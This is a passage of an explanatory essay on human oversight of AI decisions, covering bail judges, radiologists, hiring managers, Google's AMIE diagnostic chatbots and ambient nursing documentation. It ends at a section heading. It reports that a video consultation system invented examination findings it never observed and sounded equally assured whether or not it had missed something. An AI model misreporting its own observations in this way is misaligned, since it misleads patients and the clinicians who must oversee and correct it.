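The data fit this account. When the model's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although an ideal reasoner with the same information would have lowered them. A version of the formula that assumed radiologists ignored the overlap fitted their answers much better than one that assumed they allowed for it.

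### When advice helps and when it hurts

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out when ignoring the overlap costs more than the advice is worth. In its notation, τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the precision of the person's own information, and τ_A that of the AI's. Precision is the inverse of the average squared error, so higher is better. A further number, λ, grows with the overlap that the person ignores. If T is the sum of the three precisions, the average squared error of a person who takes the advice is

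1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the error of someone who combines independent information correctly, and the second is the penalty for counting the shared part twice. If λ is at most 0.5, advice always helps the person. Above 0.5, it helps only if τ_A exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H), so poor advice makes the person less accurate. The table applies the formula to invented values, with τ₀ = 1, τ_H = 3 and λ = 0.75.

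| Precision of the AI (τ_A) | Error of the person alone | Error of the AI alone | Error of the person with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.219 |

The weakest AI makes the person perform slightly worse. The strongest AI makes the person perform better, but it would do better alone. Only the AI in the middle row forms a pair that outperforms both members, and for these values that happens only when τ_A is between 2 and about 3.4.

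The range widens when the person relies on things the AI can't observe, because there is less overlap to ignore. If λ were 0.25 instead of 0.75, the same person and the strongest AI would together have an error of 0.156, well below the error of either alone. By this reasoning, a nurse who reacts to a patient's expression can add more to a strong model's prediction than a doctor who rereads the chart.

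Agarwal and colleagues conclude instead that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the model's prediction with their own assessment correctly, most cases should go either to the model or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Seeing the prediction improved the average performance of 48% of the radiologists, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably showed which ones. A later analysis that they cite found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically.

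### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. The court finds out whether released defendants return for trial, but it can't learn whether jailed defendants would have. A judge who overrules a model to jail someone can therefore never be proved wrong, and a simple count of the judge's errors would include only the releases.

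Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way round this problem in a 2018 study of several hundred thousand cases in New York City. Their method works because similar defendants come before strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. Suppose two judges each see 100 such defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return to court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to return. A researcher can have a model choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 7 of those 10 had failed to return, the model's policy would release 80 people with 11 failures, compared with the strict judge's 15. All these outcomes are known because the lenient judge released everyone the model chose from. The method can test a policy of jailing more people than the lenient judge did, but it can't show how the people that judge jailed would have behaved if released.

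They estimated that a model could have reduced missed court dates by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by about 42% without increasing missed dates. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to return to court.

The researchers built this model after the judges had made their decisions, so the judges weren't overruling it. But the judges had information that the model lacked, such as the defendant's demeanour and what the lawyers said in court. To see whether this information helped, the researchers built a second model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. It made better decisions than the judges did, much as formulas fitted to clinicians' judgments of personality profiles had beaten the clinicians. This suggests that when judges departed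 from their usual practice, they were on balance responding to noise.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. The data come from a US city and begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The researchers developed a way to estimate the accuracy of overrides even though the outcomes of jailed defendants are missing. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

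The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that their overrides were fairer as well as more accurate. Its evidence on what made these judges different is only suggestive, but they seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, and to react less strongly to striking events. Someone who saw only the average over all the judges would have missed this group and had reason to think that a court should forbid overrides, when it might do better to find out which judges' overrides improve on the algorithm.

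A judge may also follow a recommendation for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. A judge who follows official advice to release someone is presumably blamed less if the release goes wrong.

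Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. So a low rate of overrides doesn't show that people trust a model or have nothing to add. A nurse may stay silent about a patient with a low risk score because they expect trouble for contradicting it.

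### Hiring managers who made exceptions

Employers have the same gap in their data, because they learn how long someone stays in a job only if they hire that person. In a 2018 paper, the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Once the companies began using it, new workers stayed about 15% longer. But managers could still make exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

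Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If the exceptions had reflected real knowledge about applicants, those workers should have stayed longer. Green applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who still wants a job weeks after being passed over may be unusually keen to have it. Managers may also have cared about something other than how long a worker would stay. The researchers checked whether the workers hired as exceptions were more productive and found no sign that they were. Together, the results suggest that these managers mostly overruled the test because of mistaken impressions or personal preferences.

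### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The best field evidence in favour of human overrides comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, and decide whether to send someone to investigate. For a time, the system miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared those scores with the ones the system should have shown.

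Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They didn't know about the fault, so they must have been responding to something else, such as what the caller said or what they could see in the family's records.

This design avoids the problem of missing outcomes by using the corrected score as the standard, instead of what happened to the children. It can show that staff noticed when a score was badly out of line with the other information they had, but not whether they would improve on a score that was working properly. That task is harder, and most of the bail judges failed at it.

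*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes research in which these screeners, by drawing on other information, were especially likely to avoid errors of omission, where nobody investigates a case that needed it. A nurse corrects the same kind of error by escalating. In interviews, screeners were unsure what information the model had and wanted the software to show them. Without knowing this, they risked counting the same fact twice, like the radiologists, or leaving out a fact because they assumed the model had it. In the paper's own experiment, prompting people to think about what a model can't observe changed how they combined its output with other information.

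### The average of a hundred experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on combinations of people and AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of people or AI alone. It tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

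That average is a poor guide to what a nurse can add, because it covers many tasks in which the person and the AI worked from the same information. Hemmer and colleagues similarly criticize earlier research, much of which studied how to explain an AI's advice without first checking that the person had anything to contribute. In the house-price experiment, the AI was more accurate than the people, yet those who had a photograph still improved on its estimates. Private information makes such a gain possible but does not guarantee it. The radiologists had private information too, and the AI's advice did not help them on average.

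Guo and colleagues tested this in an experiment. People's decisions improved more when the AI's predictions contained more information that their own judgments lacked. They improved further when an explanation pointed out where that information was, which a standard explanation of the prediction did not do.

### People who check an AI's answers

AI companies face a related problem, because they pay people to rate their models' answers, and those answers are becoming harder to check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how well people and an AI fact-checker could judge whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The fact-checker, which could search the web, was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, who could also search, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority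 vote.

The fact-checker was much less reliable on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 60.5% of them, compared with 71.3% for the people. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones, although a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

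They then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When the fact-checker displayed its reasoning, verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much, a tendency called automation bias. When it displayed only search results and quotations, people benefited where it was right without being misled where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that people were right about roughly 85% of the difficult sentences.

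Evidence may work better than a verdict because people can check it against what they already know, whereas they may simply average a verdict with their own judgment. A warning system could show a nurse that a patient's breathing rate has risen over six hours, without adding a risk score.

As people became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them perform worse. A hospital that tests a display on newly trained staff could therefore reach a conclusion that no longer holds a few months later.

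Experts can err by rejecting correct AI answers as well as by accepting wrong ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. For some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with their confidence and reasons, and then chose a final answer. The teams did better than the people or the AIs alone. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one in 1.7%.

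Teams most often rejected a correct answer from one AI teammate when the other AI shared their mistake, doing so 64.5% of the time. The AIs' stated confidence was nearly useless for telling who was right when people and AI disagreed. Similarly, a worried nurse may find it harder to persuade a doctor who thinks a patient is well if the doctor has also seen a low risk score, even though the score may only reflect what the doctor has already read in the chart.

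The radiologists and trivia players in these experiments, who were experts, gave AI too little weight, while the online raters, who weren't chosen for any skill at checking facts, gave its verdicts too much. The experiments therefore don't support a general rule that people defer too much to machines. Expertise may not be the whole explanation for the difference, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

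### What the good overrides have in common

People overruled models well when they had a specific fact that the model lacked or had wrong, and that someone else could have confirmed. The photograph was such a fact. Whatever in the records or the call made a faulty child-welfare score look wrong was probably another. People did badly when they relied on a general impression of a person, as most of the hiring managers and judges seem to have done. A nurse's worry can be based on a specific fact or a general impression. If the nurse says "He can't finish a sentence", a doctor can check that in a minute. "I don't like the look of him" may be just as accurate. Physicians' early ratings of sepsis suggest that some overall impressions are, but a hospital would need records of past worries from that nurse or similar nurses to know whether this one is.

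Feedback probably matters too, though the evidence is less direct. The trivia players learned the right answer after each question, and their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Some of this may be because weaker teams had been knocked out. Judges and hiring managers get much poorer feedback, because they never see how the people they turned away would have done. Hospitals can give better feedback, since a patient stays on the ward whether or not anyone acts on a nurse's worry. A hospital could tell each nurse what the doctor found after every escalation, and what happened to the patients she worried about but didn't report.

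None of these studies tested the effect of time by giving some people more than others. The radiologists had no time limit, took just under three minutes per patient on average, and still combined the evidence badly, so time alone is evidently not enough. Time matters most when there is something to check. A screener who doubts a score needs a few minutes to open the family's file, and a nurse who doubts one needs time to go back to the patient before the system closes the alert.

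## Supervising a consultation from what the AI has gathered

A nurse who doubts a risk score can go back to the patient. A doctor who approves the result of a consultation held entirely by an AI doesn't have that option, because they have never met the patient and know only what the AI collected. The five arrangements for dividing decisions were all based on the assumption that the nurses had seen the patients themselves.

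The idea is appealing where doctors are scarce, because an AI can take a long history from one patient while the doctor sees another, and the doctor still makes the decisions that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

### An AI that asks but does not advise

The most detailed test comes from Google. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of the company's diagnostic chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE). It interviews patients by text and may ask about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history, but it may not give individualized medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, it replied that the worry was natural but that it could not discuss specific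 possibilities.

g-AMIE interviews the patient in three phases. It first takes a general history. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses, which it does not share, and asks questions that would help tell them apart. Finally, it summarizes what the patient has said so that the patient can correct any mistakes. A second program checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice.

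The supervising doctor reviews the case later on a single screen, with the full transcript on the left, a note in the middle, and a draft message to the patient on the right. The note follows the standard format that doctors use to hand over patients, covering what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

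### What the supervisors added

Vedadi and colleagues had actors play patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often see patients under a doctor's supervision. The clinicians also worked by text and had to follow the same rule against giving advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then supervised the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and another 19 judged the results.

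| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualized advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after supervision rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

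The figures for diagnosis come from an automated rater built on Gemini, the family of models that also powers g-AMIE, but the independent doctors' ratings showed a difference in the same direction. The comparison is a poor measure of how good the clinicians are in their own jobs, because none of them had trained for this way of working, and doctors in particular learn to form and discuss a diagnosis as they take the history.

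Supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation. The time for full consultations comes from an earlier study in which doctors typed to patients, so supervision might save less time, or none, compared with an ordinary spoken visit.

The supervising doctors' edits made g-AMIE's list of diagnoses worse more often than better, worsening it in 13 of the 60 scenarios and improving it in about 4. They did better with the human clinicians' cases, improving 12 of the early-career doctors' lists and 10 of the other group's. Some of this contrast may be regression towards the mean, since a list that is already good has more room to get worse. The independent doctors judged the supervisor's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In most of the others, they thought the supervisor had edited the message badly.

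Vedadi and colleagues found that supervisors consistently fixed one kind of error, misstatements of what the patient had reported, which a doctor can detect by comparing the note with the transcript. g-AMIE's notes sometimes contained these errors, about as often as the clinicians' notes did. In one case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then called an inflamed gallbladder less likely because that pain was absent.

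These results fit the radiologists' experiment, in which experts who worked from the same X-ray as the model gained little on average from seeing its predictions. The supervisors had no information that g-AMIE lacked, so they could add only their judgment, which was apparently no better than g-AMIE's on diagnosis.

### What drops out of a typed conversation

A text interview loses some unrecorded context but may recover other kinds. A mother who has noticed that her baby no longer laughs can type this if asked how the baby is behaving. g-AMIE covered more of the warning signs than the clinicians did, so it may well be better than a hurried doctor at collecting cues that patients and families can put into words.

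A supervisor reading a transcript misses cues that the patient doesn't notice or doesn't think to mention. In an ordinary visit, the doctor would see the patient's colour, hear their breathing, and watch how they get out of the chair. The measurements section of the note was often empty unless the patient had reported something like a temperature taken at home.

In interviews after the study, the supervisors asked for the option to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance, and said they would always need to verify certain warning signs and examination findings themselves. But a phone call helps only if the doctor has a reason to make it. A doctor who reads that a patient is vomiting blood will want to call, but nothing in the transcript prompts a call to a patient who is grey and sweating yet has typed calm, complete answers.

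The study could not measure how much this matters. An actor playing a patient with a blood infection has a healthy colour and breathes normally. The scenario defines the correct answer, and the actor can convey the relevant facts in writing. Supervisors could not lose marks for missing cues that the actors did not display. The clinicians in the comparison groups couldn't see the patient either, so they also lacked the advantage they would have had in a clinic.

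### Giving the system a camera and a microphone

Less than a year later, researchers from Google and two American medical centres reported on a system that could see and hear. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a flare-up of chronic lung disease, who might never type that they are struggling to breathe. Evaluators reading the chat might still rate it highly if it was polite and thorough.

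The new system, AI co-clinician, talks with patients over a video call. One component speaks to the patient and responds to what it sees and hears. A second, slower component tracks possible diagnoses in the background and tells the first what to ask or examine next.

The system used cues that no transcript would have contained. In an asthma case, it asked the patient to demonstrate an inhaler, saw that the patient hadn't shaken it and was holding it too far from the mouth, and taught the correct technique. It recognised a skin condition from marks on the knuckles. It had a patient with suspected gallbladder disease press below the right ribs while breathing in, to see whether pain cut the breath short. In a case of myasthenia gravis, which makes muscles tire quickly, the patient held out both arms only briefly. The system asked for a full 30 seconds, and the arms began to drift.

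Shah and colleagues compared it with a version without the background component, with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, which could request still frames from the video, and with three experienced primary care doctors. Ten hospital doctors in training played the patients in 20 scenarios and scored each consultation. Each AI system completed 30 consultations, as did the primary care doctors as a group. The table gives average scores as percentages. The first three rows are ratings that apply to any consultation, and the others come from checklists written for each case.

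| Measure | AI co-clinician | Doctors | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 73 | 84 | 36 |
| Management plan | 82 | 90 | 41 |
| Past medical history | 39 | 93 | 13 |
| Deciding how urgently the patient needs care | 92 | 92 | 55 |
| Checking for warning signs | 67 | 87 | 20 |
| Treatment steps | 69 | 88 | 43 |
| Physical examination | 51 | 73 | 18 |

The system matched the doctors at judging urgency but did worse on everything else in the table. In 140 comparisons, each covering one skill in one scenario, the doctors did better in 72, the system did better in 19, and the rest were ties. The patients could not tell the AI systems apart, but they knew when they were talking to a doctor, which may have favoured the doctors.

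Shah and colleagues distinguish signs that appear only when the doctor asks for a movement or test from signs that are present without any request. The system was much weaker on the second kind, which is closer to what worried nurses describe, such as a changed expression or an odd way of breathing. Nobody prompts the observer to look for these signs.

### Good manners and missing questions

The general ratings made the system look safer than it was. It scored well on its diagnoses and plans and spoke fluently and professionally throughout, but the checklists revealed specific failures. It did not properly ask a patient with depression about self-harm. It correctly told a patient with suspected heart trouble to go to the emergency department, but would not say which tests should follow. It asked another patient to "follow my finger", a physical test it could not perform.

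The human doctors became less fluent when they were less sure, so their fluency was some guide to their competence. The system sounded equally assured whether or not it had missed something. A supervisor who has learned to listen for hesitation over years of working with junior colleagues would therefore get no warning from the system.

The general ratings were also less consistent. Two different actors played 10 of the scenarios, so Shah and colleagues could check whether both ranked the doctors and the AI systems in the same order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was 0.92 for the overall checklist score, but only 0.14 for the rating of clear explanations and slightly below zero for the rating of addressing the patient's concerns.

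The most serious failure for a supervisor is what Shah and colleagues call "contextual completion". The system sometimes reported examination findings it had never observed, apparently because they fitted the rest of the case. It described sounds that a doctor would need a stethoscope to hear. In a case of pancreatitis, the patient pointed to the navel, and the system took this to be the upper abdomen. It also inferred, without checking, that the abdomen hurt when pressure was released.

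An invented finding can do more harm than a missing one. If the note leaves the abdominal examination blank, a supervisor can see that nobody examined the abdomen and ask someone to do it, but a plausible invented finding gives the supervisor no reason to ask. Shah and colleagues want future systems to label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred. That would help, as long as the system assigns the labels correctly.

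The gap between the system and doctors might be wider or narrower with real patients. The actors were medically trained and followed examination instructions precisely, which many patients at home would not do. They also weren't ill, so they could imitate weakness or pain but not pallor. The doctors knew researchers were watching and probably worked more carefully than usual.

### Is the human advantage permanent?

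AI co-clinician is evidence against the claim that a machine will never notice what a good nurse notices, which defenders of human oversight sometimes assume. In July 2025, g-AMIE could only read text. The video consultations began that October and ended in February 2026. Models have improved quickly since then, so the scores in the table are best treated as a lower bound on what current models can do.

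Doctors have always judged patients partly by whether they look old for their age, and a model can turn that impression into a number that another model can use. In 2025, Dennis Bontempi and colleagues described FaceAge, which estimates a person's age from a photograph. By its estimates, patients with cancer looked about five years older than they were, and those who looked older tended to die sooner. Adding the estimate improved doctors' predictions of survival among patients with incurable cancer, raising the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80.

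Cameras pick up some details that people cannot see. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in 2018 that a model could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye specialists had not known that these photographs differed by sex.

These examples don't settle what happens with an acutely ill child. FaceAge measures slow changes, while a parent notices a sudden one. A model could detect that sudden change only if it had recordings of the child when well. It would also need many examples to learn from. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, mention a model for diabetic eye disease that learned from 128,175 graded photographs. Because so few feverish children have sepsis, hospitals would have to film very large numbers of them to build an equivalent collection, and many parents might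 refuse.

The human advantage therefore depends on what a hospital chooses to record, and it will probably shrink gradually as hospitals record more cues. Touch and smell will take longer to capture than sight and sound. When a patient at home has only a keyboard, these cues are still missing, just as they were before AI co-clinician was built.

Better sensing doesn't by itself help the supervising doctor, either. If only the model receives the camera feed, the doctor still gets a written account of what it showed. But the doctor could also watch a recording of the patient. Even half a minute of video would provide some evidence that didn't depend on the AI's description, and would reveal if a reported examination had never taken place.

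### A clinic in Boston

The best evidence from real patients comes from a study in which they still saw a clinician after talking to the AI. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted by text with a version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. The study ran from April to November 2025. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients which diagnoses they might discuss with their clinician. The clinician was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient.

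A doctor also watched every chat live through a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress. No chat had to be stopped, but the doctors spoke up in three cases, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date the AI had got wrong. "Zero safety stops" is accurate but leaves out these remarks, two of which concerned emergencies and which nobody would have made if the system had been unsupervised.

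Of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, the AI had listed the final diagnosis for 90% and ranked it first for 56%. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. It usually came from the clinician's judgment, which the AI's list may have influenced if the clinician had read it beforehand. Independent doctors rated the AI's and the clinicians' plans as similarly safe, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and less wasteful. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the AI proposed broader investigations because it had no access to the patient's record, physical examination or tone of voice.

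The chats sometimes revealed that the record was wrong. Two patients had to leave the study partway through because their real concerns, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, were not the reasons listed for their appointments. Patients may find it easier to type such concerns than to tell a receptionist.

Clinicians returned 60 surveys about these visits, and in 16 they reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. This happened because the AI was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to email the documents. It probably did little harm in Boston, since the clinician then met the patient and could take the history again. If the doctor's only role had been to approve the transcript, those patients would have either had to wait or had it approved by someone who hadn't read it.

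Clinicians who had read the material mostly found it helpful, and several said the visit shifted from gathering information to verifying it. The doctors who supervised the chats warned that this could lead to overreliance, or to anchoring, in which a clinician sticks to the first diagnosis suggested. A clinician who arrives with a list of seven possible diagnoses may not look as hard for an eighth. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether that happened.

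The patients were also a selected group. The clinic's staff had already judged that none needed emergency care, and all could use a computer and spoke English. The group therefore included few of the patients most likely to have a dangerous illness they couldn't describe in writing.

Companies already run similar services. Vedadi and colleagues describe K Health, an American online clinic where a chatbot interviews patients and a licensed clinician reviews the transcript before dealing with the patient directly. At Alan, a French company, a general practitioner must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and others who work with medical AI in the United States, found that systems sold as autonomous run under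 near-total human oversight in practice.

### What the law asks of the supervisor

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system.

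The high-risk category includes most AI that needs outside certification as a medical device. The Act originally applied these duties to such devices from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028. For AI that triages emergency patients, which the Act lists separately, the new date is 2 December 2027.

In the United States, by contrast, a 2016 federal statute exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. This is a condition for the exemption, not a general duty of oversight. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so a system that examined patients by video would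 probably need FDA authorization even if professionals could review the basis for its recommendations.

g-AMIE's screen seems to go a long way towards what both sets of rules describe. The doctor can read the conversation, see the reasons for each diagnosis, change the plan and refuse to send it. But "the basis for a recommendation" naturally means the information that the software used. If a patient's grey skin never reached the transcript, the doctor can review the entire basis, find the reasoning sound, and approve a dangerous recommendation. FDA guidance does ask software to tell the professional about relevant unknowns, such as missing data. Software can report that nobody entered a blood pressure, but it can't report that the patient looks worse than yesterday if it has no way of knowing.

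So a supervisor without independent evidence can catch errors such as a misquoted symptom or an unsafe drug, but this meets only part of the purpose of these rules. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require the supervisor to have a source of information besides the system, though a regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective without one.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in American malpractice law, under which doctors can be liable both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring good advice. A doctor who approves consultations from transcripts faces that liability with less information than one who has met the patient.

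The volume of notes makes the problem worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that one company's note-drafting software covers more than a million patient encounters a week, far more than clinicians can check closely. Developers therefore use other AI models to judge the notes. Eight such judges in one study were good at detecting added or altered facts, but little better than chance at detecting removed ones. Their performance partly recovered when they checked each fact in the transcript against the note, but this check would not help with a cue that the transcript never captured.

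A hospital could instead spend some of the time it saves on seeing patients. Suppose a full consultation takes a doctor 10 minutes and reviewing an AI's consultation takes 6. Following up the review with a full consultation for 4 in every 10 patients would then use up the whole saving. Most of these follow-ups should go to patients whose transcripts raise a doubt. But Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of the cases that an AI judge has passed, and the same reasoning applies here. If doctors called a random sample of patients by video soon after the interview, including some whose transcripts looked unremarkable, the hospital could estimate how often the AI's account leaves out something a doctor would have seen.

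## Hospitals where charting and alerts run through AI

Nurses on a ward meet their patients, unlike a doctor who approves an AI's consultations, and they will go on noticing things that no model receives. How much this helps patients depends on what nurses write down, how well staff can judge a patient without AI, where they direct their attention, and what later models learn from the record. AI could change all of these, but the evidence is uneven. Researchers have tested directly whether AI erodes skill, though mainly in colonoscopy and with conflicting results. The evidence on attention comes mostly from interviews, and the effect on nurses' charting is still a prediction. The effect on later models follows from simple arithmetic, but its size in real hospitals is uncertain.

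### Software that listens to silent work

Ambient documentation software drafts the patient's record from what is said during care. It suits doctors, whose work is largely conversation, better than nurses, who do much of theirs in silence. OR Manager's *Ambient AI reshapes nursing workflows and boosts patient interaction* (2025) describes a pilot of Microsoft's Dragon Copilot at Mercy, an American health system. Mercy spent about a year preparing the tool for nurses, who had to learn to say aloud the observations they usually kept to themselves. Even then, "pulses are palpable" was too vague for the software, and nurses had to specify whether they had felt the pulse at the wrist or the foot.

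A nurse can learn to say a patient's pulse aloud, but it is harder to say in front of him that he looks worse than yesterday. Doctors who use AI scribes describe the same difficulty. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors in and around Toronto in late 2024 and watched five of them at work. Fourteen described drafts that left out things nobody had said aloud. One had discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient, and the draft omitted the metastatic cancer behind the conversation, which neither had mentioned because both already knew about it. The same doctor described telling a patient that a lump needed further investigation, then typing that it was large, fixed to the chest and concerning.

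That note was complete only because the doctor remembered to finish it, and a nurse with six patients would have to remember too. Most of the doctors had used the software for less than six months. The products have probably improved since 2024, but better transcription still can't capture a facial expression that nobody describes aloud.

AI scribes may have more trouble with children's visits. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a comparison of AI and human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI's notes were about as good as the human scribes' for adults but worse for children, possibly because a parent does much of the talking. Doctors in Huang and colleagues' study often had to correct who had said what. The software also sometimes turned passing remarks into findings, and one draft listed heartburn as the main diagnosis when the patient had only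 mentioned it.

Speech recognition also works better for some patients than for others. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ronquillo, 2026) cites a test of four systems on conversations between home-care nurses and their patients. All four were less accurate for Black patients than for white patients, and the gap was widest for emotional and social language. An example of such language is "I just don't feel right," which was one of the things that worried the Dutch nurses.

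### What listening could add

Typed records also omit a great deal. *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* points out that staff don't fully document what they say on ward rounds, and that most institutions don't routinely document handovers. If one nurse tells the next "I don't like his colour", the remark usually isn't recorded. Software that listened to the handover could record it. Ambient documentation may well capture more than typing does of the remarks staff already make to each other.

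It could also give nurses more time with patients. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review, cites a multi-site study in which clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled appointments. *Beyond Time Saved*, an evaluation framework that shares its main title with Ronquillo's commentary, cites a meta-analysis that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, but the studies it included were generally of low quality.

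The figures for nurses come mostly from organisations with an interest in the result. Mercy reports that its nurses spend less time at the computer and more at the bedside. At Advocate Health, another American health system, more than 80% of nurses who use such a tool report meaningful time savings. That figure comes from *AI won't fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, a Fierce Healthcare opinion article co-written by Advocate's executive in charge of nursing innovation. In a study of German long-term care, nurses estimated that they spent about 31 fewer minutes on documentation, but Ronquillo notes that the first author and all the observers worked for the company that made the software. The nurses also spent slightly longer checking entries (1.5 minutes, up from 0.8) and looking up information (4.9 minutes, up from 3.5).

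The saved minutes matter here only if staff spend some of them looking at patients. Two of the 17 doctors Huang and colleagues interviewed said they noticed more nonverbal cues now that they weren't typing. One mentioned patients breathing fast or guarding a sore part of the body. Two is a small number, but these doctors raised the subject themselves in open interviews, and others might have agreed if asked.

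The same software could therefore help a doctor notice more and record less of it. The doctor would then have a greater advantage over a model that reads the record, but colleagues reading the chart would learn less of what the doctor knew.

Developers have begun to address omissions. *Ambience Healthcare Unveils AI-Native Inpatient Nursing Suite to Reduce Cognitive Burden* (Pennic, 2026), a trade report on a product launch, describes software that turns a nurse's spoken assessment into flowsheet entries. It links each value to the nurse's words, and the nurse confirms the value before it enters the record. This should catch invented findings, like those Google's video system produced, but not missing ones. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* describes a tool that leaves a visible gap in the draft when a nurse has not mentioned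 an essential item. The tool is for incident reports, but a ward could use the same idea to ask nurses how a patient looks compared with yesterday.

### When the timing of an entry loses its meaning

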